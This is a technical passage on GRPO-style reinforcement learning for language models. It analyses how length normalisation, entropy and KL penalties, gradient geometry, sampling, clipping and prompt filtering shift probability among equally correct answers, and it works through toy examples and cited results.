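GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens of each rollout before averaging over rollouts. If correct answers A and B have the same positive advantage, but A takes 1,000 tokens and B takes 3,000, each token of A gets three times the weight of a token of B. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* concluded that this favours short answers among correct outputs and long ones among wrong outputs, because a longer wrong answer spreads its negative advantage over more tokens. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length, and DAPO gives every token in a group the same weight.

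The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reported that Dr. GRPO, which also drops the standard deviation, stopped wrong answers from growing ever longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong rollouts roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole outputs instead of single tokens. Neither result shows how much probability moves from longer correct solutions to shorter ones.

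Length normalisation also leaves the set of optima unchanged. When every rollout is correct, the advantages are zero, so dividing them by length has no effect. The division can steer a policy towards A while its accuracy is rising, but a policy that always answers B would continue to do so.

A length penalty in the reward can change the optimum. *DAPO* gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, then subtracts a penalty from outputs longer than 16,384 tokens. The penalty grows linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens, the maximum length. If A takes 8,000 tokens and B takes 12,000, neither is penalised and they remain tied. If B takes 18,432 tokens, its reward falls to 0.5, and always answering A becomes the only optimum.

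GRPO's normalisation can make even a tiny penalty matter. Suppose all ten rollouts in a group are correct and one runs slightly over the length limit. If its penalty is 0.1, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.03, so the long rollout has an advantage of −3 and the others have +0.33. If the penalty is 0.001, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion and the advantages are the same, apart from the effect of a small constant added to avoid dividing by zero. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that received a small extra reward for making predictions. When every attempt in a group failed, differences in the extra reward could dominate the advantages. DAPO avoids the problem in all-correct groups by discarding them, but a recipe with a length penalty and no such filter can still have it.

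### An entropy bonus favours an even split

Some recipes add an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability. The objective becomes accuracy plus τ · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y) is the entropy and τ sets the strength of the bonus. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* argues that for any small enough τ, the only optimum splits probability equally among the correct outputs and gives none to the wrong ones.

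An entropy bonus does split probability equally among the correct outputs, but wrong outputs lose all their probability only in the limit as τ goes to zero. Apart from a constant, the bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, so the earlier formula gives an optimum proportional to exp(r(y)/τ). In the example, A and B each have 42.2% at τ = 1, and the wrong answer has 15.5%. At τ = 0.1, A and B each have almost exactly half, and the wrong answer has about 0.002%.

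Even in the limit, this differs from the conditioned reference, which gives A two thirds, because the entropy bonus does not depend on the reference model's probabilities. The bonus also applies to individual wordings rather than to the methods they express. If one method has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has ten, an equal split over outputs gives the first method 99% of the probability.

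A language model has far more than three possible outputs, and nearly all of them are wrong. If wrong outputs outnumber correct ones by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, τ must be below about 0.0043 for the optimal policy to answer correctly even half the time. *TRE* (2026) describes how an ordinary entropy bonus makes unsuitable tokens more likely at every step, and how a single bad token can ruin a long chain of reasoning. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) finds that the usual bonus can fail when there are very many possible responses and few are good.

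The experiments in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* suggest that the even split is not reached in practice. They measured the fraction of mathematical expressions in a correct solution that did not appear in other correct solutions to the same problem. This fraction averaged 0.182 after ordinary GRPO and 0.154 with an entropy bonus, so the bonus made correct solutions slightly more alike by this measure.

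### Strategies have success rates

The proof that all fully correct policies tie applies to individual outputs, which are either right or wrong. A strategy, such as solving a geometry problem with coordinates, covers many outputs, some of which contain mistakes. The strategy's average reward is its success rate, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose the reference model uses an algebraic method in two thirds of its attempts and gets 60% of those right, and uses a geometric method in the other third and gets 90% right. Its overall accuracy is 70%. A model that made no errors but kept the same proportions among correct outputs would match the conditioned reference, using the algebraic method 57% of the time and the geometric method 43%.

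Now suppose training can change how often the model chooses each method but can't make either method more reliable. Accuracy is then the average of the two success rates, weighted by how often the model uses each method. At β = 0 there is no longer a tie, and the only optimum is to use the geometric method every time, which gives an accuracy of 90%.

A KL penalty does not save the algebraic method if it is weak. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when success rates are fixed, the optimal probability of a strategy is proportional to its reference probability times exp(success rate/β). For the two methods this gives:

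| β | Algebraic method | Geometric method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66.7% | 33.3% | 70% |
| 1 | 59.7% | 40.3% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 87% |
| Limit as β shrinks to 0 | 0% | 100% | 90% |

As β shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy therefore preserves the relative proportions of correct outputs if the model can filter out mistakes. If it can't, the policy concentrates on one strategy, and a small difference in reliability is enough to decide which. At β = 0.001, if one strategy succeeds one percentage point more often than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000.

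Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a number puzzle, long arithmetic expressions and difficult mathematics problems. They sorted solutions into patterns and compared models before and after reinforcement learning. To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave each model the beginning of a solution that followed the pattern and let the model finish it. Training moved the models towards patterns with higher success rates. The success rates sometimes barely changed, most clearly on the number puzzle. For two of the three tasks, they used another language model to define the patterns, and they acknowledge that these categories need further checking.

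Real training probably falls between the two cases, since models can learn to make fewer mistakes as well as switch methods. The pressure to abandon a method depends on how much less reliable it is than the alternatives. If training raised the algebraic method's success rate to 90%, the two methods would tie again and the pressure would disappear. Without a penalty, though, the objective would not restore any probability the algebraic method had already lost.

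A model's structure can also make it impossible to filter out every mistake and keep every correct answer. Dymetman built a small example with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are correct. The policy's choice of last token depends only on the middle one. If such a policy is always correct, it can produce at most three different sequences, one for each middle token, so it can't reproduce the conditioned reference, which covers all nine.

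Starting from a reference model with 35% accuracy, Dymetman optimised the penalised objective by gradient ascent. At β = 0.2, the policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The structural limit explains why most of the nine sequences disappeared, but not why only 000 remained at β = 0.1. A mixture of 000, 111 and 222 can be just as accurate and lies closer to the reference model, so it would have scored higher, but gradient ascent did not find it.

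## Which of the equally good policies do exact updates reach?

When many policies are equally good, the update rule determines which one training approaches. The simplest case has a single prompt and exact updates, which average over all possible rollouts and so have no sampling noise. In the running example, natural-gradient updates keep the ratio of A to B at 2:1 all the way to perfect accuracy. Ordinary gradient ascent increases the likelier answer's share among correct answers, and the ratio reaches about 14:1 at 99% accuracy.

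### Natural-gradient steps keep the proportions

A natural-gradient step multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its advantage, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With raw rewards and a step size η, the new policy is

π_new(y) = π(y) · exp(η · r(y)) / Z.

Every correct output gets the same factor, exp(η), and every wrong one gets 1. As before, subtracting the average reward would not change the resulting policy. Each step finds the policy that maximises expected reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the current policy, so one step from the reference model with η = 1 gives the earlier penalised optimum at β = 1.

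In optimisation theory, this is a mirror-descent step. Mirror-descent methods improve an objective while staying close to the current point, and they differ in how they measure closeness. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies linear models in which many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. It proves that if mirror descent reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one closest to its starting point by its own measure of closeness, whatever the step sizes. Researchers call such a preference implicit regularisation because no term in the objective produces it.

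Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved the corresponding result for reinforcement learning. Natural-gradient training converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy as the step size approaches zero. The theorem also covers sequences of decisions, such as a language model's choices of tokens, if the policy's probabilities can be set freely in every situation. For a single prompt, the closest optimal policy is the conditioned reference.

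*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Sensing via Mirror Descent* (2021) explains why mirror descent converges to the optimum closest to its starting point. Each step reduces the divergence to every optimum by the same amount. In the running example, "always A", "always B", the even split and the conditioned reference start with divergences of 1.61, 2.30, 1.26 and 1.20. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, every correct output's probability has grown by a factor of 3.3, so each divergence has fallen by log 3.3, or 1.19, leaving 0.42, 1.11, 0.07 and 0.01. A divergence can't be negative, so only the smallest of the four, the conditioned reference's, can reach zero.

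Gunasekar and colleagues warn that some natural-gradient methods take a straight-line step instead of the exact mirror step, and can end at a different optimum when steps are finite. This doesn't matter with one prompt and a 0/1 reward. A straight-line step multiplies each output's probability by 1 + η · (r − p), where r is the output's reward and p is the accuracy, so all correct outputs still share one factor. With η = 0.5, A goes from 20% to 27% and B from 10% to 13.5%.

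### Stopping early acts like a penalty

After T natural-gradient steps, each correct output's probability has been multiplied by exp(ηT) before rescaling. The penalised optimum uses exp(1/β) instead. The two policies are therefore identical when

β = 1 / (ηT).

With η = 0.1, a run with no penalty reaches the optimum for β = 1 after ten steps, with 54% accuracy, and the optimum for β = 0.1 after 100 steps, with 99.99% accuracy. Stopping it at 100 steps therefore gives exactly the same policy as training with β = 0.1 to convergence. Müller and Cayci prove the continuous-time version, in which the policy at time t is the optimum for penalty strength 1/t.

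The number of steps thus plays the role of the penalty coefficient, except that a penalised run converges to its optimum, while an unpenalised run keeps raising its accuracy for as long as it continues. The formula assumes that the rewards stay fixed, but GRPO divides them by a standard deviation that changes as accuracy rises, so 1/β becomes the sum over steps of η divided by that step's standard deviation. In the example, with η = 0.1, training reaches 99% accuracy in 55 steps with raw rewards and in 19 with GRPO's advantages. Both runs keep the ratio of A to B at 2:1 throughout.

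### Ordinary gradient steps favour the likelier answer

A language model doesn't store probabilities directly. It computes a score called a logit for each option, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling. The simplest model of training gives every output its own adjustable logit. The gradient of accuracy with respect to the logit of output y is then

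π(y) · (r(y) − p).

A natural-gradient step changes the logit by an amount proportional to r(y) − p alone. The ordinary gradient has an extra factor of π(y) because the model updates on its own samples. A appears in twice as many rollouts as B, so its logit rises twice as much. At the start of the example, the gradient is 0.14 for A, 0.07 for B and −0.21 for the wrong answer. After one step of size 1, A has 25.4% and B has 11.9%, so the ratio of A to B has risen from 2:1 to about 2.15:1.

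*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes how this factor slows learning in games. In one example, an agent plays matching pennies against an opponent that chooses heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. When the opponent switches, the agent should switch too, but by then it rarely plays tails, so the gradient on tails is small and the agent learns slowly. To help agents adapt faster, the paper removes the factor with a one-line change to the update. The same factor also slows the rise of a correct answer that starts with a low probability.

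Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for GRPO. They group outputs into "reasoning modes", each with its own logit, and follow the average update in very small steps. Let s be a correct mode's share of the correct probability, and let C be the sum of the squares of all these shares. C is also the chance that two correct rollouts use the same mode. With a reliable verifier, each share changes at a rate proportional to

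s · (s − C).

A mode gains share if its share s is above C, the sum of the squared shares, and loses share if s is below C. In the example, C is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56, so A gains and B loses. A mode can gain for a while and lose later. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, C is 0.345, so the second mode grows slightly until the first mode's growth raises C above the second mode's share.

Rad and colleagues conclude that whichever correct mode is most likely at the start ends up with all the probability, unless several are exactly tied for first place. The probabilities of wrong modes instead even out as their total shrinks, because common wrong answers appear in more rollouts and so the updates push them down harder.

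Two other papers derive the same drift. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) study a model that mixes several fixed behaviours and learns only how often to use each. They prove that if two behaviours tie for the highest reward and at least one other earns less, the ratio of the more likely behaviour's probability to the less likely one's rises throughout training. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* shows that the expected change in log(A/B) is proportional to the difference between the two probabilities, multiplied by the advantage of a correct output. It describes the drift as growing as the gap widens, but the advantage shrinks as accuracy improves. In the running example, GRPO's advantage for a correct answer falls from 1.53 at 30% accuracy to 0.10 at 99%, and the drift ends weaker than it began.

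The direct evidence in these papers comes mainly from mathematics and small simulations. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* trained a softmax policy with three correct outputs, and probability concentrated on the one that was most likely at the start. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on Python problems without a KL penalty, but they were testing the effect of an unreliable verifier and measured only accuracy. Barzdukas and colleagues also trained language models, but one behaviour earned more reward than the other, so their experiments did not test equally good policies.

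### From 2:1 to 14:1

The equations from Rad and colleagues also show how much concentration comes with a given gain in accuracy. Write s(A) and s(B) for the two answers' shares of the correct probability, and W for the sum of squared shares among wrong outputs. For ordinary gradient ascent on accuracy,

rate of change of log(A/B) = p(1 − p) · ( s(A) − s(B) ),

rate of change of log( p/(1 − p) ) = p(1 − p) · ( C + W ).

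Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

change in log(A/B) per unit of log-odds of accuracy = ( s(A) − s(B) ) / ( C + W ).

The factor p(1 − p) cancels, and so would any other factor that depends only on accuracy, including GRPO's division by the standard deviation. REINFORCE and GRPO therefore pass through the same mixes of answers, at different speeds. On a single prompt, dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would not change how concentrated the policy is when it reaches 90% accuracy.

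The running example has only one wrong answer, so W is 1. The formula's value starts at 0.333/1.556, or 0.21, and rises towards 0.5 as A's probability approaches 1.

This example can be solved exactly with simple arithmetic. Each output has a weight, which is its unnormalised probability, and the weights start at 20 for A, 10 for B and 70 for the wrong answer. The reciprocals of the correct outputs' weights start at 1/20 = 0.05 for A and 1/10 = 0.10 for B, and both fall by the same amount because each logit moves in proportion to the output's probability. The changes in the three logits add up to zero, so the product of the three weights stays at 14,000.

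Suppose training has lowered both reciprocals by 0.04. A's is now 0.01 and B's is 0.06, so their weights are 100 and 16.7. The wrong answer's weight must be 14,000/(100 × 16.7), or 8.4. Accuracy is therefore 93%, and the ratio of A to B is 6:1. The same calculation gives the rest of the path:

| Accuracy | A and B with natural-gradient steps | A and B with ordinary gradient steps | Ratio with ordinary steps |
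|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% and 10% | 20% and 10% | 2:1 |
| 50% | 33.3% and 16.7% | 35.5% and 14.5% | 2.4:1 |
| 70% | 46.7% and 23.3% | 53.1% and 16.9% | 3.1:1 |
| 90% | 60% and 30% | 75.1% and 14.9% | 5.0:1 |
| 99% | 66% and 33% | 92.5% and 6.5% | 14:1 |
| 99.9% | 66.6% and 33.3% | 97.6% and 2.3% | 43:1 |
| 99.99% | 66.7% and 33.3% | 99.2% and 0.7% | 133:1 |

B initially gains probability from the wrong answer. It peaks at about 17% when accuracy is near 75%, and falls back below its original 10% when accuracy reaches about 97%. Most of the concentration therefore happens late, when accuracy is already close to its maximum.

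The 14:1 ratio assumes a single wrong answer. If the 70% is instead spread evenly over ten wrong answers, W falls to 0.1 and the ratio at 99% accuracy is about 190:1. If it is spread over a huge number, the ratio is about 350:1. Each wrong answer is then so rare that its logit hardly moves, so accuracy rises almost entirely because the correct logits increase, mainly A's. Language models can be wrong in many ways, so the running example may understate the effect.

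### How long does B survive?

B disappears completely only in the limit of endless training. A's reciprocal can fall from 0.05 towards zero, so its weight can grow without bound. B's reciprocal is always 0.05 larger than A's, so its weight can never exceed 20. The ratio of A's weight to B's therefore has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. With one wrong answer, cutting the error rate by a factor of ten increases the ratio only about threefold.

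Progress also slows as errors become rare. Rad and colleagues find that with GRPO's advantages, the error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of updates. In the running example, the ratio of A to B then grows in proportion to t, so doubling the length of a long run roughly halves B's probability. With raw rewards, the error rate falls only as 1/t and the ratio grows as the square root of t, so the run must become about four times as long to halve B's probability. Natural-gradient steps reduce errors much faster because each one divides the odds of a wrong answer by exp(η).

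In practice, training stops long before the limit. At 99% accuracy, 64 samples have a 99% chance of including at least one B if the ratio of A to B is 14:1, but only a 17% chance if it is 350:1. Both policies are far more concentrated than the conditioned reference.

### What has its own logit?

So far, A and B have each had a single logit. If they are strategies with many possible wordings, the outcome can reverse. Suppose A's 20% is split evenly among 20 wordings, each with its own logit, while B's 10% belongs to a single output. B is ten times as likely as any one wording of A, so its logit increases the most. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the ratio has gone from 2:1 in favour of A to about 4:1 in favour of B.

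Natural-gradient steps avoid this problem because they multiply the probability of every correct output by the same factor, which preserves the probability ratio between any two groups of correct outputs.

Rad and colleagues assume that each reasoning strategy has its own logit, and so predict that the likeliest strategy wins. A language model has logits for tokens instead. When a single early token decides between two strategies, its logit behaves much like a strategy's logit. But the likelier strategy may not win if the two separate gradually or if one has many more wordings. The model also computes all its logits from shared parameters, so an update to one output changes others. It is therefore safer to predict that ordinary gradients alter the strategies' proportions than to predict which strategy will benefit.

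### A penalty for leaving the current policy

*Rate or Fate?* contrasts ordinary GRPO with what it calls "GRPO with KL regularization", and shows that the second follows the natural-gradient path. Its KL term has coefficient 1/η and measures divergence from the current policy, which changes with every update. This is the mirror step described earlier, and it doesn't pull the policy back towards the original reference model. The result therefore doesn't show that the usual KL penalty, which uses a fixed reference, preserves the proportions during training. The paper analyses that penalty separately.

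A mirror step requires solving the whole penalised problem before replacing the comparison policy, so adding a penalty of this kind to GRPO's loss is also not enough to produce one. At the first gradient update, the policy is still identical to the comparison policy that generated the rollouts, so the divergence between them and its gradient are both zero. If training makes only one update before replacing the comparison policy, the penalty has no effect, and A's logit still gets twice the push of B's. With many small updates on the same penalised problem, the policy would approach the mirror step and the ratio would return to 2:1.

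### Why *RL's Razor* reaches the opposite conclusion

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) states a theorem that seems to contradict the winner-take-all result. Under the theorem, policy-gradient training with a 0/1 reward and no penalty converges to the optimal policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. In the running example, that policy would be the conditioned reference, with A and B in the ratio 2:1.

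The proof treats training as a repeated cycle of two operations:

- Sample from the current policy and keep only the correct outputs. This gives a target distribution, which is the fully correct distribution closest to the current policy.
- Fit the policy to that target as well as the model allows, then start again from the new policy.

A freely adjustable policy converges in one round. The first target assigns probability two thirds to A and one third to B, the policy matches it, and later rounds change nothing.

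Policy-gradient training doesn't finish the second operation because, as the proof shows, each update takes only one gradient step towards the target. For each logit, the gradient towards the target is the target probability minus the current one, which is 0.47 for A and 0.23 for B. A's logit therefore rises faster, and the ratio goes above 2:1. If the target stayed fixed, later steps would correct this, because A would overshoot its share and the gradient would push it back. But training recomputes the target from the new policy. Once the ratio is 2.15:1, the new target is also 2.15:1, so later steps don't bring the ratio back to 2:1.

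According to the appendix of *RL's Razor*, the policy still converges to the closest optimum under imperfect fitting if the fitting errors have a finite total. A counterexample shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose the first fit gives A 80%, B 10% and the wrong answer 10%, which misses the 2:1 target by a divergence of 0.28. If every later fit is perfect, the total error is 0.28, but the ratio of A to B stays at 8:1 because each new target keeps the previous policy's ratio. A finite total error may be enough for the policy to converge, but not necessarily to the closest optimum.

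Shenfeld and colleagues note that algorithms such as GRPO use advantages instead of raw rewards, but argue that this leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. They also caution that neural networks may not have the geometry the proof needs, so training may miss the exact optimum. The gap between one gradient step and a complete fit is a separate problem, and it appears even in the three-output example, where the policy can represent every distribution.

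The theorem describes a method that samples from the model, keeps the correct outputs and trains on them until the fit is complete. Its conclusion also holds for natural-gradient steps. For ordinary policy gradients, a weaker version of the claim is more plausible. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) distinguishes a strong implicit bias, which leads to the closest solution, from a weak one, which only favours nearby solutions. In the running example, ordinary gradient ascent approaches "always A", which is closer to the reference model than "always B" but isn't the closest optimum.

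A policy can have a small divergence from the reference and still be highly concentrated. At 99% accuracy, the policy from ordinary gradient steps has a divergence of 1.35, compared with 1.14 for the policy from natural-gradient steps, but B has 6.5% with ordinary steps and 33% with natural-gradient steps.

Results about large neural networks don't settle which path a real model follows. *Stochastic Mirror Descent on Overparameterized Nonlinear Models* (2019) shows that if training starts near parameter settings that fit the data exactly, it ends approximately at the closest one. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, closeness is measured by straight-line distance between parameter settings, and two policies can be close by that measure without having similar ratios of A to B. A softmax policy also can't reach perfect accuracy with finite logits, so it has no exact optimum nearby to which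 such a theorem could apply.

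## What do small samples and clipping do to the proportions?

Training can't average over every possible output, so for each prompt it draws a small group of rollouts, often 8 or 16, and estimates the update from those. On average the estimate still favours the likelier correct answer, as exact updates do. But chance can also put one of two equally likely correct answers ahead, and later updates then widen the gap. Clipping and prompt filtering change how fast this happens and which outputs it affects.

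### Chance differences within a group

In the running example, a group of eight rollouts contains 1.6 As and 0.8 Bs on average, but about 43% of groups contain no B, and B outnumbers A in 19% of groups. If A and B each had a probability of 15%, their counts would still differ in 74% of groups.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* describes the loss of variety as a cycle with four steps:

1. Likelier correct outputs appear in more rollouts, and chance makes the counts unequal even when the probabilities are equal.
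2. Every correct rollout in a group has the same advantage, so an output's total push grows with its count.
3. The push widens the probability ratio between common and rare correct outputs, which makes the next counts more unequal.
4. An output whose probability falls far below 1/K, where K is the number of rollouts in a group, rarely appears and so rarely gets a push.

With K = 8, the threshold of 1/K in the last step is 12.5%. An output with a probability of 10% appears in 57% of groups, one with 1% in 7.7%, and one with 0.1% in 0.8%. An output's average push is proportional to its probability both above and below the threshold, so the paper goes too far in concluding that outputs well below it get effectively no gradient and cannot recover. The difference is in timing, because a rare output gets one large push after a long wait instead of a small push at most steps.

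Training may end before a rare solution appears. In the paper's language model experiments, each prompt was used twice, with eight rollouts each time, so a solution with a 1% probability had only a 15% chance of being sampled. This calculation doesn't account for strategies the model can learn from other prompts.

The paper also argues that a correct output loses probability whenever it is missing from a group. With GRPO this is only sometimes true. Suppose a group from the reference model contains two As, six wrong answers and no B. The advantages add up to zero, so B's logit stays the same while A's rises and the wrong answer's falls. After one step of size 1, B's probability rises from 10% to 11.6%, but A's rises from 20% to 35.8%, so the ratio of A to B goes from 2:1 to 3.1:1. Later in training, when wrong answers are rarer, B does lose probability when it is missing. If A has 75%, B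 15% and the wrong answer 10%, a group of seven As and one wrong answer reduces B to 11.9%.

### Three correct outputs and an arbitrary winner

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* tested the cycle on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and a separate logit for each. GRPO trained it for 300 steps from three different starting points, with five runs from each:

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Shares of the correct probability | Winner |
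|---|---|---|
| 4:2:1 | 57%, 29%, 14% | The likeliest output in all five runs |
| 1.5:1.2:1 | 41%, 32%, 27% | The likeliest output in all five runs |
| 1:1:1 | 33% each | One output in three runs, each of the others in one |

From the 4:2:1 start, the entropy of the distribution over correct answers ended at about 16% of its maximum, which corresponds to the most likely correct answer holding about 96% of the correct probability. From the 1.5:1.2:1 start, the entropy ended at about 32% of its maximum, which corresponds to a share of about 90%.

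With exact updates, no output would win from an equal start, because equally likely outputs would get equal updates and stay equally likely. Sampling breaks the tie, and training then enlarges the lead because it favours likelier outputs. The paper attributes the result to whichever output was over-represented in the first batch. But later batches can reverse a small lead, so the winner probably emerges over several steps. Five runs are too few to estimate each output's chance of winning.

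### Urns and genetic drift

The paper compares this process to a Pólya urn. In the simplest version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn of coloured balls, then returns it with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely to be drawn again.

The urn concentrates on one outcome less strongly than GRPO does. Each draw adds one ball of the drawn colour, whereas a softmax update adds to an output's logit and so multiplies its weight. If the urn starts with two red balls and one blue, red's expected share stays at 2/3 however many balls are drawn. In any single run, the share settles at a random value and both colours survive. If each draw instead doubled the weight of the drawn colour, red's expected share would rise to 70% after one draw.

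Rad and colleagues compare the noise in GRPO to genetic drift. In a finite population, the frequency of a gene variant changes by chance from one generation to the next, even if the variant doesn't affect survival. Eventually one variant takes over, and a variant that starts at 2/3 of the population has a 2/3 chance of doing so. Rad and colleagues add this kind of noise to their equation for the average update, and credit the approach to *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025).

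| Process | Average share of A, starting from 2/3 | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| Pólya urn | Stays at 2/3 | A random mixture |
| Genetic drift without selection | Stays at 2/3 | One variant, with a 2/3 chance that it is A |
| GRPO with one logit per output | Rises | Nearly all on one output, usually A |

The noise in one update is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√K, where K is the group size, so quadrupling the group size halves the noise. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the average movement about the same and reduces the accumulated noise by about 30%. Neither larger groups nor a lower learning rate removes the average preference for the likelier answer.

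### When does the movement stop?

As accuracy rises, more groups are entirely correct, and these leave the proportions unchanged. At 99.9% accuracy, more than 99% of groups of eight are entirely correct.

Small groups also limit how much a rare mistake counts. One wrong answer among eight always has an advantage of −2.65, whereas with exact updates its size would grow without limit as mistakes became rarer. Once mistakes are much rarer than one per group, the error rate therefore falls as 1/t, more slowly than the 1/t² rate that Rad and colleagues derived. In the running example, the ratio of A to B then grows as the square root of t, as it does with raw rewards.

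The movement never stops completely, because a softmax policy always has some chance of making a mistake. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a policy with several equally good outputs and one bad one. Its theorem states that, without a KL penalty and with small enough steps, REINFORCE and GRPO both eventually put all the probability on a single good output. This is plausible for GRPO even though the good outputs earn the same reward, because each update on a group with both right and wrong answers favours, on average, whichever good output is ahead, and such groups keep occurring, though less and less often.

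However, the proof has a gap. It shows that the ratio of the leader's weight to a rival's grows on average, but this doesn't imply, as the proof requires, that the reciprocal shrinks on average. If a ratio is equally likely to double or halve, both it and its reciprocal grow by 25% on average.

The gap matters most for REINFORCE with raw rewards, which keeps updating a policy that is always correct. Suppose such a policy gives output A probability 2/3 and output B probability 1/3. With a step of size 1, drawing A raises log(A/B) by 2/3 and drawing B lowers it by 4/3, so the average change is zero and the ratio wanders without a preferred direction. It moves most slowly when one output has nearly all the probability, so a long run would spend most of its time near an extreme, but which output is more likely could still change. GRPO avoids this because it makes no update when every answer in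 a group is correct.

### What clipping does to rare tokens

Clipping has an effect only when training makes several updates on the same batch of rollouts, as in *DAPO*, which makes 16. It compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the batch, and the two are identical at the first update. With the usual limits of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage gets none once its probability has fallen by 20%.

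*DAPO* argues that the upper limit holds back rare tokens. A token at 1% can rise to only 1.2% on one batch, while the limit for a token at 90% is 108%, so it never restricts that token. Consistent with this, the tokens that hit the upper limit had a measured average probability below 20%.

Clipping does more harm because the pushes on a rare token come unevenly. A token with 1% probability is missing from 85% of groups of 16, so most of its growth has to come from the few groups in which it appears. Clipping limits these large gains but not the small, frequent gains of common tokens. Sampling alone makes a rare output's progress irregular, and clipping also slows it on average. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping does not change the average direction of training when steps are small enough. This is consistent with *DAPO*, because small steps rarely reach the clipping limits.

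*DAPO* raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, a change it calls Clip-Higher. If a token with a probability of 1% gets the largest permitted increase on ten batches and loses nothing in between, it reaches 6.2% with the old limit and 11.8% with the new one. *DAPO* leaves the lower limit at 0.2, because a looser one would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero. By this reasoning, loosening the upper limit tends to raise entropy, and loosening the lower limit tends to reduce it.

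*DAPO* reports that with the usual clipping limits, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups were nearly identical. Clip-Higher kept entropy higher and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. *DAPO* added its changes one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order.

Higher entropy doesn't always mean more variety among correct answers. *DAPO* found that GRPO's original way of averaging the loss could raise entropy by failing to penalise gibberish and repetition in very long responses. The entropy curves and accuracy scores don't show whether rare correct solutions survived.

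### What prompt filtering does

*DAPO* replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. This raised accuracy from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of its changes.

Filtering does not directly favour A or B, but it removes a natural limit on how fast the proportions concentrate. At 99% accuracy, only 15% of groups of 16 contain a mistake and so can shift the proportions. If every prompt were this easy, filling a batch with such groups would take nearly seven times as many prompts, and each update would include nearly seven times as many of them as it would without filtering. The optimiser's rescaling of small gradients may already offset part of this difference.

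On a hard prompt, a rare solution may be the only correct one. If its probability is 1%, it is missing from 85% of groups of 16. Every rollout in those groups is wrong, so they don't lower its probability. When it appears, it is usually the only correct rollout and has an advantage of 3.87. Rare solutions are therefore more likely to be lost on prompts that also have a common solution.

### Rewarding correct answers or penalising mistakes

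Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of the update. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight rollouts per problem. One version learned only from correct rollouts and another only from incorrect ones. They then drew 256 samples for each test problem. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@256, in per cent:

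| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Correct rollouts only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Incorrect rollouts only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 / 96.3 | 8.5 / 43.3 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Penalising mistakes alone raised pass@1 almost as much as GRPO did and never reduced pass@256. Rewarding correct answers alone reduced pass@256 on all three tests. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point gap between GRPO and penalising mistakes alone equals one problem. The 5.7-point gap on MATH between penalising mistakes alone and rewarding correct answers alone is stronger evidence.

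Entropy followed the same pattern: it fell fastest when training on correct rollouts only, stayed near the base model's level when training on incorrect rollouts only, and ended up in between with GRPO and PPO. When Zhu and colleagues gave correct rollouts a tenth of their usual weight, the model scored 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256 on MATH.

Rewarding correct answers did not always reduce pass@k when training also penalised mistakes. With a second model, Qwen3-4B, GRPO reached a pass@64 of 98.2% on MATH, compared with 98.0% for training on mistakes alone. Training only on correct rollouts did not improve this model. None of these pass@k scores directly measures the relative probabilities of different correct answers.

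### Where does the freed probability go?

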